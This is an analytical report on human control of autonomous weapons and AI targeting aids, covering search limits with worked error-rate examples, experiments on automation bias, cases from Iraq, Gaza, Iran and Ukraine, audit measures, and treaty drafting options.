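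Users can limit the types of target, the area, how long the weapon searches and the number of engagements. They can add a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals. A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area. Users also need to know the number and type of munitions the weapon can deliver, since a large warhead can kill civilians even when it hits the right target.

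Limits on target type work best for objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to such objects and prohibiting those designed or used to target people directly. A scenario by Persi Paoli and colleagues shows what this would exclude. A supply convoy travels in poor light through farmland and villages, on a road that civilian vehicles also use. The convoy includes two armoured vehicles, two military lorries and an unknown number of commercial vehicles, one of which carries specialised munitions or air-defence parts.

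A target profile might identify the armoured vehicles fairly well, but it could hardly identify the commercial vehicle with the valuable cargo, which looks like any other lorry and is a military objective only because of how the enemy is using it. Under the ICRC proposal, the attacker could not use an autonomous weapon against that vehicle, and would have to identify it by other means and use a weapon that a person aims.

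Users can also control the surroundings instead of the weapon. Navies declare exclusion zones and warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay away, and armies can put up fences and signs. These measures need upkeep and depend on civilians receiving and obeying the warnings.

### An illustrative search

A simplified example with invented figures shows how much the limits matter. A munition searches 100 square kilometres for a type of military lorry. The area contains 200 civilian vehicles that resemble the target, and the software has a 0.5% chance of misidentifying each one. The munition examines each vehicle once, and a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about another more or less likely.

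The chance that the software gets a single vehicle right is 0.995. The chance that it gets all 200 right is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one misidentification is therefore 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The same calculation for a smaller area gives these results:

| Search | Similar civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one misidentification |
|---|---|---|
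| 100 square km | 200 | 63% |
| 10 square km, short search | 20 | 10% |
| 10 square km, with 20 more vehicles entering each hour for six hours | 140 | 50% |

The software has the same 0.5% error rate in every row, so the risk differs only because the munition encounters different numbers of civilian vehicles. Reducing the area to a tenth cuts the risk from 63% to about 10%, but leaving the munition there for six hours undoes most of that reduction. A limit on area therefore protects civilians much less without a limit on time. IHL sets no acceptable percentage, but a commander who expected a 63% chance of misidentifying a civilian vehicle could hardly claim to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects.

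A cap on engagements limits how many vehicles the munition can strike. If the munition carries several warheads, there is about a 26% chance that it will misidentify two or more of the 200 vehicles, but with a cap of one engagement it can strike only one of them. The cap does not make the software more accurate, so if the military lorry has already left the area, the chance of a wrongful strike is still 63%. If the lorry is there, the munition may find it first and stop searching, which lowers the chance to about 37%, assuming that the munition always recognises the lorry and comes across the vehicles in random order. A cap also does not protect people standing next to whatever the munition hits.

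Real errors are often not independent. If the 200 vehicles are all the same model and covered in the same snow, software that mistakes one for a target will probably mistake many. In the extreme case, the software gets either all 200 right or all 200 wrong, and the chance of any error falls to 0.5%. A cap is most valuable here because it prevents a shared error from causing a long series of strikes.

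The error rate may also be higher in the field than in the tests. If unfamiliar conditions doubled the rate to 1%, the chance of at least one misidentification over the large area would rise to about 87%. Users who know only the test result would not notice this increase.

### Intervening after launch

After launch, people can correct a mistake only if they can follow what the weapon is doing and cancel the attack or deactivate the weapon. They do this through an interface, which UNIDIR (2022) describes as important for understanding the situation and overriding the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues point out that an operator who sees a target through a video link is in a different position from one who sees a symbol on a radar screen. They also suggest that interfaces could show how accurate the displayed information is likely to be.

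The operator also needs time. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the delay between a person's decision and its execution by the weapon can range from milliseconds to minutes. If, for example, a munition displays a target ten seconds before it strikes and an abort command takes four seconds to arrive, the operator has six seconds to look at the picture, understand it and decide.

Boulanin and colleagues adapt a scale from work by Daniele Amoroso and others that is finer than the loop labels. On this scale, people may deliberate about a target before any use of force, choose one from a list that the system provides, approve one that the system has selected, or only hold a veto. Of these systems, only one that attacks unless someone vetoes the attack is formally autonomous, but a system whose operators approve targets without real deliberation is autonomous in effect.

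Deliberation requires training. Boulanin and colleagues cite John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who says operators should learn how the weapon works in its intended environment, what its limitations are, when to trust it, and how to handle battlefield risks and unusual cases. They also need regular practice, because unused skills fade.

Controlling an autonomous weapon may take more than one person. Boulanin and colleagues also report a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which operating robots safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. By this formula, one munition with one payload needs three people, and ten such munitions need 21. Watching the targets, the surroundings and the weapon's condition are separate tasks, and each becomes harder as munitions are added, though an army might think this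 many people excessive for a simple munition.

Operators must also have the authority to refuse an attack. Combatants can show restraint even when the law would permit them to shoot. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a weapon that fires at anything matching its target profile removes this discretion, unless a supervisor has the time and means to override it. A veto button also gives operators little real power if they have to justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval.

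### Substituting one component for another

The example of the 200 vehicles shows how supervision and advance limits can replace each other. Suppose the munition has a live video link, and the operator recognises and stops nine out of ten mistaken attacks. The chance that the munition wrongly strikes any given vehicle falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Over the full 100 square kilometres, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is then about 10%, the same as for an unsupervised munition in a tenth of the area. An army without a reliable link would have to accept the smaller area to get the same result. (Whether operators really catch nine out of ten mistakes is a question for experiments and combat records.)

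Links also fail during attacks. Boulanin and colleagues advise users who expect jamming to rely more on restricted target types and fail-safes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes "last mile" autonomy, in which the weapon makes the final selection within highly specific parameters that people have already chosen, from the autonomy of a weapon that normally has an operator and acts alone only if it loses contact. Users of the second kind of weapon should set the limits for its unsupervised mode before launch, since nobody can add them after the link has failed. In the example, the munition could switch to a 10-square-kilometre search area when the signal drops, or abandon the attack.

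One component of control cannot always substitute for another, because some depend on others. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes a sequence in which awareness informs the choice of weapon and the control of its context, and awareness and context control together make prediction possible. For example, users who do not know where the civilians are cannot compensate by setting a smaller search area, because they do not know where to put it.

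*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) instead combines similar components into a single score for cyber weapons. The components are how well the deploying state understands the weapon, can predict its actions, can override it and can audit its decisions afterwards, and how much time the state has to intervene. The score is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest component, and improving one component never lowers it. The paper found no published relative weights for the five components.

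If the five components are averaged with equal weights, a system with full marks on four and zero on override still gets 80% of the maximum, even though time to intervene is useless to operators who have no means of intervening. A better method would set a minimum score for the components on which others depend and allow trade-offs only above it. Boulanin and colleagues lean towards this approach. They expect most attacks to need all three types of control, in varying proportions, and do not accept that human involvement at earlier stages can replace control at the point of use.

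*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects that it is paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their abilities to meet requirements of human control, and proposes replacing the idea of control with "command". The paper defines meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene. The objection is strong against that definition, since constant supervision is impossible under jamming and too slow against missiles. It is weaker against limits set in advance, because a munition confined to 10 square kilometres can still operate without a link and react faster than a person.

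### Open sea and city

The right combination of components depends on where the attack takes place. Boulanin and colleagues ask how predictable, observable and controllable the environment is, and how far the enemy can interfere. A narrow target profile and a time limit may be enough without live supervision on open sea far from shipping routes, but not in a shipping lane full of neutral tankers.

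In a city, a judgement can go out of date within minutes, so limits set before launch are unlikely to be enough. Users then need to supervise the weapon live and be able to intervene, or else use a different weapon.

The same function can require different control even in the same place. iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, gives the example of a counterattack on the source of enemy fire, where people must first understand the specific situation at that source and make a legal judgement. Shooting down an incoming shell above a military camp may require much less, because the shell is plainly a military target and there may be no civilians below, whereas the gun that fired it may be next to a house.

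Because of these differences, the expert group's drafts of 2024 and 2025 use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes wide agreement that something like this is necessary and growing agreement that people may exercise such judgement before deployment, but considerable disagreement about what the judgement consists of. In 2025 the group's chair was still asking whether direct control is necessary (Human Rights Watch, 2025) and which contextual factors should determine the amount and timing of control (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

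A fixed minimum requirement would be easier to verify, but the same rule can be too lax in one place and too strict in another. A maximum search area of 10 square kilometres would allow a munition to search the centre of a large city, but not 100 square kilometres of empty sea. Requiring an operator to approve every target could prevent some mistakes in the city, but would also stop a ship's missile defence from working automatically.

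Some requirements apply in every context. Boulanin and colleagues consider the most basic to be that designers must enable users to restrict the weapon's parameters. Users also need to understand what will trigger the weapon, whether they launch it at sea or in a city. To identify the other requirements, Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that planners can start from an intended use and work out what is technically required for the weapon to be used lawfully, such as the accuracy of its sensors, its override functions and the precision of its geographical limits. Two armies could do this in good faith for the same city and arrive at different minimum requirements, and the phrase "context-appropriate" does not determine which of them is right.

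## How well do people supervise automated weapons and targeting systems in practice?

Live supervision protects civilians only if operators notice the machine's mistakes and act on them. Some operators accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias), while others reject good output because a machine produced it (algorithm aversion). Researchers have looked for both problems in experiments and in the records of fatal accidents.

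### Two air-defence accidents

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace both accidents partly to failures in the automated functions that track aircraft and distinguish friendly ones from enemy missiles. They add that the organisation's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

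In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's computer had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for this classification were much broader than the threat in Iraq warranted. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules for self-defence and fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

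The Patriot crew could have withheld fire, but they had little time and little independent information that might have given them a reason to. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a different mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. They may have misread the display without distrusting it. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* classes both accidents as cases of people misinterpreting information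 from automated systems.

### Experiments on machine advice

Accident reports cannot show how often people accept wrong advice, because nobody investigates the cases that end well. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

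Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is a crude measure of automation bias, because participants also switch when good advice helps them correct a mistake.

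Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the first experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the algorithm's advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the algorithm was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

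The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. This figure is less reliable than it looks. The number of trials in the comparison matches the number of all easier rounds with algorithmic advice, which would include rounds where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues note that participants may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

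The better-supported finding is that cadets paid attention to evidence of reliability. They switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while civilians switched almost equally often in both cases. Training may explain this, but West Point also selects its cadets, so the experiment does not prove it. The cadets were identifying aircraft on a screen for course credit, and nobody has shown that they would do as well after months of night shifts.

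*Black Box Warfare*, a study that Schneier (2026) drew attention to in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid. Shereshevsky (2026), who co-wrote the study, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

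This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers trust machines automatically. However, the study compared people's willingness to approve strikes, not their ability to notice that a target is wrong. Someone who is cautious about software can still miss the one civilian on a list. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them, and no commander was waiting for more targets.

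In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether people can tell correct computer labels from wrong ones. They showed officer cadets short films from the viewpoint of a gunner protecting a patrol. In each film, a person produces a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet decides whether to shoot. Some films had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels had no significant effect, either in the first round with 54 cadets or in a second round with 27 others and blurred images. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake.

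The cadets made many errors of their own, deciding correctly in 78% of the clear films and 69% of the blurred ones. In one series of clear films, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a person in uniform produced a rifle but 32% when the same person produced an oddly shaped camera. Cadets remained highly confident even when they were wrong, so an operator's assurance that they judged carefully is poor evidence that they judged well.

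Another pair of experiments found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats in a simulation and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to change their judgement from civilian ally to enemy than from enemy to civilian ally, which suggests that bad advice is less likely to persuade people to kill than to spare.

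The Australian cadets had 20 seconds and could usually see for themselves what the person was holding. People seem to resist wrong advice best when they can check the facts themselves. An officer who receives a name and a score from a targeting aid cannot do this unless someone supplies the underlying intelligence.

### Time pressure and explanations

Most experiments on time pressure and explanations come from civilian work, so they are only indirect evidence about soldiers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but participants under pressure gave the software's suggestions more weight, which made their errors worse. Reliability can also weaken supervision, because a supervisor who has seen a long run of correct identifications has little reason to study the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016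 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations. The Israeli result calls for similar caution, because more detail made soldiers readier to approve the software's targets, which is an improvement only if those targets are lawful.

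It may be better to show people the evidence without the machine's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on people checking factual claims when the software was unsure. Seeing only the software's evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right, and made no significant difference where it was wrong. The forms of help that people relied on more were the most useful when the software was right and the most damaging when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 difficult questions. People who saw the model's answers adopted wrong ones more often than not, while people who solved parts of the problem without seeing its answers did not show the same overreliance. A weapon's interface could display the camera image and ask for the operator's judgement before showing the software's classification,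 though this takes time that missile defence does not allow.

Expertise gives limited protection against software errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on decisions in teaching, professional tutors gave wrong answers in 66% of cases where the software's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay people. Both groups did better without any suggestion from the software.

Even so, people and software together can make fewer mistakes than people alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the legal requirements for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. Unaided, the reviewers did worse than the software on every requirement. With its help, they generally did better than either alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and correct recommendations improved their accuracy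 more than wrong ones reduced it. If the same holds for identifying targets, a rule that barred operators from using software assistance could increase civilian harm.

### Human approval in Gaza and Iran

Armies increasingly use targeting aids, which sort intelligence and recommend people or places to attack. A person approves each recommendation and a crew carries out the strike with an ordinary bomb or missile, so these aids are not autonomous weapons. But human approval can become a formality when the software produces recommendations faster than people can examine them.

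Israel used two such aids in Gaza. Gospel recommended locations for attack, and Lavender searched for suspected members of armed groups. Israel's use of software to find targets is undisputed. The opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

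How carefully people checked the recommendations is in dispute. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets and that reports suggested many operators approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that such short checks would probably reflect a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. In 2026 the documentary *NAZA* added testimony from 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026).

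Israel's military replies that its software only helps analysts manage intelligence. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, it said that such tools had reduced collateral damage and made a "human-led process" more accurate, and an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The legal journal *JUSTICE* describes a procedure in which a trained analyst identifies each target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. RUSI reports that the stated goal for Gospel is a "complete match" between the software's recommendations and a human analyst's. Kahn and colleagues cite later Washington Post reporting and consider the early accounts of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence level that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

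The testimony and the official account are partly compatible. Two people can follow the procedure and still approve a target within seconds, because a rule about who must sign does not determine how long they spend reviewing the target. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders decided how much uncertainty to accept for thousands of people at once. Operators could not correct that decision by spending longer on each file.

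When the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

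The pace of strikes is a reason to ask how long people spent reviewing each target, but it cannot establish the answer. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, yet if 50 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each could spend 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have studied many of the targets before the war.

The most serious known case is the strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believed that a person made the final decision. By late October, however, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and AI's role remained unresolved. *When Algorithms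 Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research centre CIGI, cites later reporting that outdated intelligence, rather than AI, was probably responsible.

These accounts may all be true. Software can recommend a site based on an old record, and an officer can approve it after checking only that the recommendation matches the record. The officer would then have made the final decision without learning anything that could have changed it. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to ask how old the information was and look at a recent image.

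There is little evidence on whether targeting aids reduce civilian harm overall. Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of Maven in Somalia in *Maven's dawn* and found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, with no sign that the software had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the rise, since the pattern of fighting may also have changed, but it counts against the claim that Maven's benefits are already proven.

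Targeting software can also make a campaign far more destructive even when officers review each target properly and comply with every rule on attacks. Armies have often spared lawful targets simply because they lacked the capacity to find or attack them all. Shereshevsky contrasts a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 in a day.

### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

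In Ukraine, some drones have reportedly attacked without a person approving the individual target. *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that his side expected everything in the selected area to die. The institute also describes an attack in which a Russian drone with an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

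The description of the Bakhmut attack relies heavily on claims by a manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in making the drones sound capable, and the institute cites no official inquiry. If the description is accurate, people exercised control by choosing the area, and the lawfulness of the attack depends on what they knew about who was inside it. The chip in the Russian drone does not by itself show that the drone was autonomous in the sense used here. A drone may use a chip to follow a target that an operator has already picked or to find one without help, and the wreckage may look the same in both cases.

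### What an audit could measure

None of these wars has produced public data that would let outsiders judge how well people supervised the machines. Armies could collect such data, but each measure of supervision supports only limited conclusions.

Decision time is the easiest measure to record. If a target file takes four minutes to read and an officer approves it after 20 seconds, that officer has not read it. A legal standard could treat such a record as evidence of inadequate review, unless someone else had studied the file and the officer had good reason to rely on them. A long decision time does not prove adequate review, because an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes while answering the telephone. One minimum time could not apply to all weapons, since missile defences such as the Phalanx leave only seconds to decide.

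An override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, does not by itself show how well they supervise the software. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One officer rejects 50, including 40 of the wrong ones. Another rejects 50 at random, which would catch two or three of the wrong ones on average. Both have an override rate of 5%. A rate close to zero might mean that officers approve everything, or that the software is very accurate. Such a rate could justify an inspection, but not a finding that the law was broken.

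Override rates also don't account for options the software removed before a person saw them. War on the Rocks warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the American policy institute IAPS, similarly argues that these systems shape a decision before a person becomes involved. An officer who rejects half of the proposed strikes may look independent but never learn that the software left out a safer way to achieve the same aim.

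A more direct test is for an army to plant known false targets in an exercise and count how many the operators stop. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* stresses that testers must also count how often people leave correct output alone, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. The earlier example of a supervised munition assumed an operator who stops nine out of ten mistaken attacks. If operators catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%. Even a large test may overstate how well operators perform, because they are likely to be more alert when they know that errors are coming.

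Testers can also ask operators to predict what a weapon will do in a series of situations, such as which vehicles a munition will attack in a given street, and then compare the predictions with what the weapon does. Poor predictions would be strong evidence that operators do not understand the weapon well enough to limit its effects. Good predictions would show understanding only under conditions like those in the test. They would also be weak evidence of legal judgement, since an operator might correctly predict that a munition will dive on a radar without weighing the harm to the people next to it.

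Logs could connect these measures to real attacks if they record what the operator saw, when, and what the operator decided before and after the machine's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses such records in a study of drone operators to separate warranted from blind reliance. It measures how often operators who were wrong at first accepted correct advice, and how often those who were right at first resisted wrong advice. Both measures require the operator to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, which few urgent attacks would allow.

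Both also require someone to establish the correct answer afterwards. The organisers of an exercise know it, but after an air strike it may be impossible to find out who was in the building. A wrong result does not in itself prove a violation, so logs are useful mainly as a record of the information the attackers had at the time. An investigator could use them to check whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence and whether anyone opened the latest image, even if the army refuses to show the logs to other states.

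Someone must also have a duty to examine them. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

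## In what forms could a requirement of human control be written into law?

Drafters could write a general duty to maintain human control, ban weapons that nobody can control, list particular control measures, require tests and training, or require that records be kept and examined. These rules would bind different people at different times, and an investigator would need different evidence to prove a violation of each.

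A requirement of human control could be written as an obligation of result or an obligation of conduct. A state violates an obligation of result if the required outcome does not occur, however hard it tried. An obligation of conduct requires only effort, often signalled by words such as "feasible". The choice matters for autonomous weapons because users can lose control through no fault of their own, for instance when the enemy jams a data link.

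### Precedents in three older treaties

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII on naval mines contains both kinds of obligation. Article I requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within one hour after the navy that laid them ceases to control them. A navy violates this rule as soon as it lays a mine that stays live for longer, even if no ship comes near. An investigator who recovered the mine could check its mechanism for compliance. For anchored mines, Article III requires "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping, and the warring states undertake only to "do their utmost" to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must warn shipowners as soon as military needs permit.

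The one-hour rule requires the mine to become harmless within an hour after control ends, but does not require anyone to control it in the first place. A modern version could require a loitering munition to deactivate itself within a fixed number of minutes after losing its data link.

The convention also shows how a precise rule can fail. It applied only if every state in a war was a party, and according to the legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, not the influence mines that navies developed later, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

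The CCW's amended protocol on land mines (CCW Review Conference, 1996) comes closer to requiring human-machine interaction. If hand-laid anti-personnel mines do not destroy and deactivate themselves, Article 5 allows armies to use them only inside a marked and protected area that military personnel monitor "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". An army can therefore choose between a technical limit on the mines and human monitoring of the area. An army is exempt if it cannot comply because enemy action has forced it out of the area, but the duty resumes if it regains control.

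Article 5 does not specify how many people must watch, how well they must see the area or what they must do when a civilian approaches. An investigator could easily prove that a minefield had no guards, but would struggle to prove that its guards were inattentive. A rule that merely required an operator to supervise an autonomous weapon would have the same weakness.

For mines that rely on self-destruction, a technical annex allows at most 10% to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand to still function as a mine after 120 days. If 100 out of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, a back-up such as a battery that runs down must disable at least 99 of them. To be 95% confident of meeting the one-in-a-thousand limit, an army would have to test about 3,000 mines and find none still active.

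Drafters could set a similar maximum for how often an autonomous weapon misidentifies targets, but the number would be harder to interpret. Engineers can test a mine's timer at the temperatures it will face, but recognition software may work well in open country and badly in a town, so its measured error rate depends heavily on where they test it.

The protocol also helps with evidence by requiring armies to record where they lay mines, as well as the location and operating mechanism of each booby-trap. After active hostilities end, they must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General the records for areas they no longer control, although they may withhold them for security reasons while either side's forces are on the other's territory. States could similarly require armies to keep the logs of autonomous weapons and disclose them later. Armies would probably find this harder to accept,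 because a log can reveal much more about how a weapon works than a minefield map does.

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) uses technical criteria to exempt weapons from a ban. A munition does not count as a cluster munition if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each of them weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The Franco-Swedish Bonus artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles as they fall.

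An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, which is much easier than assessing an operator's judgement. But the criteria do not require a person to choose the target object, and they set no accuracy rate. The drafters treated a machine's ability to detect a target as a safeguard because it reduces the area over which explosives fall. States could likewise use technical criteria to exempt missile defences from a rule on autonomous weapons, such as a short range and a target profile that matches only incoming munitions.

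### A general duty of control

*Draft Protocol VI* (2022), proposed by Argentina and ten other states, would add a general duty of human control to the CCW. It would require each party to "institute measures to ensure" meaningful human control throughout the life cycle of any weapon system that incorporates autonomy. Most of the sponsors are Latin American. Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined them for a 2023 version, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

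The draft defines meaningful human control partly by its purpose. It requires people to exercise as much judgement and intervention as is necessary to preserve human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability. Governments could easily disagree about how much is necessary. The rest of the definition is more concrete and requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon effectively and to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation. Taken literally, this excludes a Harpy that has no link to its crew, even over open sea where only enemy warships are present.

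The duty binds states, which must in turn bind their ministries, manufacturers and commanders. The phrase "institute measures to ensure" leaves it unclear when a state has violated the duty. On a strict reading, a state violates it whenever an operator loses control of a weapon, so an investigator needs to prove only that the link failed and the weapon remained active. On a weaker reading, the state complies if it has adequate measures in place, and a failure during one attack is only a reason to examine them. The investigator would need designs, orders and training records to do so, and the state can keep most of these secret.

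A general duty can cover weapons that its drafters did not foresee, unlike the 1907 rule on contact mines, but its supporters still want more detail. At a consultation in May 2025, the organisation Article 36 called terms such as "meaningful human control" an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance, according to Reaching Critical Will. One candidate is a duty to ensure that users understand the weapon. *Box V* (2026), a statement by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, treats users' functional understanding as a key component of meaningful human control, but the definition in Draft Protocol VI does not include it.

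In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC argued that the need for human control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". A treaty could then produce human control through specific prohibitions and limits, and courts would not have to decide what "meaningful" control means.

### A ban on weapons that nobody can control

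A ban is an obligation of result that can apply long before a war. The ban in Draft Protocol VI covers development, production, possession, acquisition, deployment, transfer and use. A state could violate it by buying a prohibited weapon, and design documents, test results or a captured weapon could serve as evidence.

The 2022 wording has a serious flaw, however. It prohibits an autonomous weapon if its designers intended it to attack outside meaningful human control "and" its use does not comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, this bans only weapons that meet both conditions. A weapon built to attack without human control would remain legal as long as its use complied with IHL and public conscience, which the sponsors probably did not intend. Replacing "and" with "or" would create two separate bans.

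Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States made a rival proposal, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It would forbid states from designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, or to conduct attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm or for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. States could develop autonomous weapons only if the weapons' effects "are capable of being anticipated and controlled" as the principles of distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use.

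The draft articles require control over a weapon's effects, whereas Draft Protocol VI requires the ability to stop the weapon. A Harpy without a link could satisfy the draft articles if its crew had good reason to believe that every radar in the search area belonged to the enemy.

Both proposals would ban few weapons for being uncontrollable, because most weapons can be controlled in some circumstances. The draft articles aim to prevent weapons that cannot comply with IHL "under any circumstances". A munition that often mistakes buses for tanks could still comply in a desert with no buses. The UN General Assembly has also reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Governments can agree on this rule fairly easily, since existing law already forbids them to use such weapons. A treaty would add more to existing law if it also prohibited developing and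 selling them.

### Lists of measures and duties of process

The law could list required measures, such as a limit on the search area, a maximum flight time and a self-destruction mechanism, so that designers and commanders know exactly what to do. A commander who launched without setting a required limit would violate the rule even if the munition hit the right target, and the mission settings would prove it. But a commander could comply with every measure and still know too little about the area to judge the attack.

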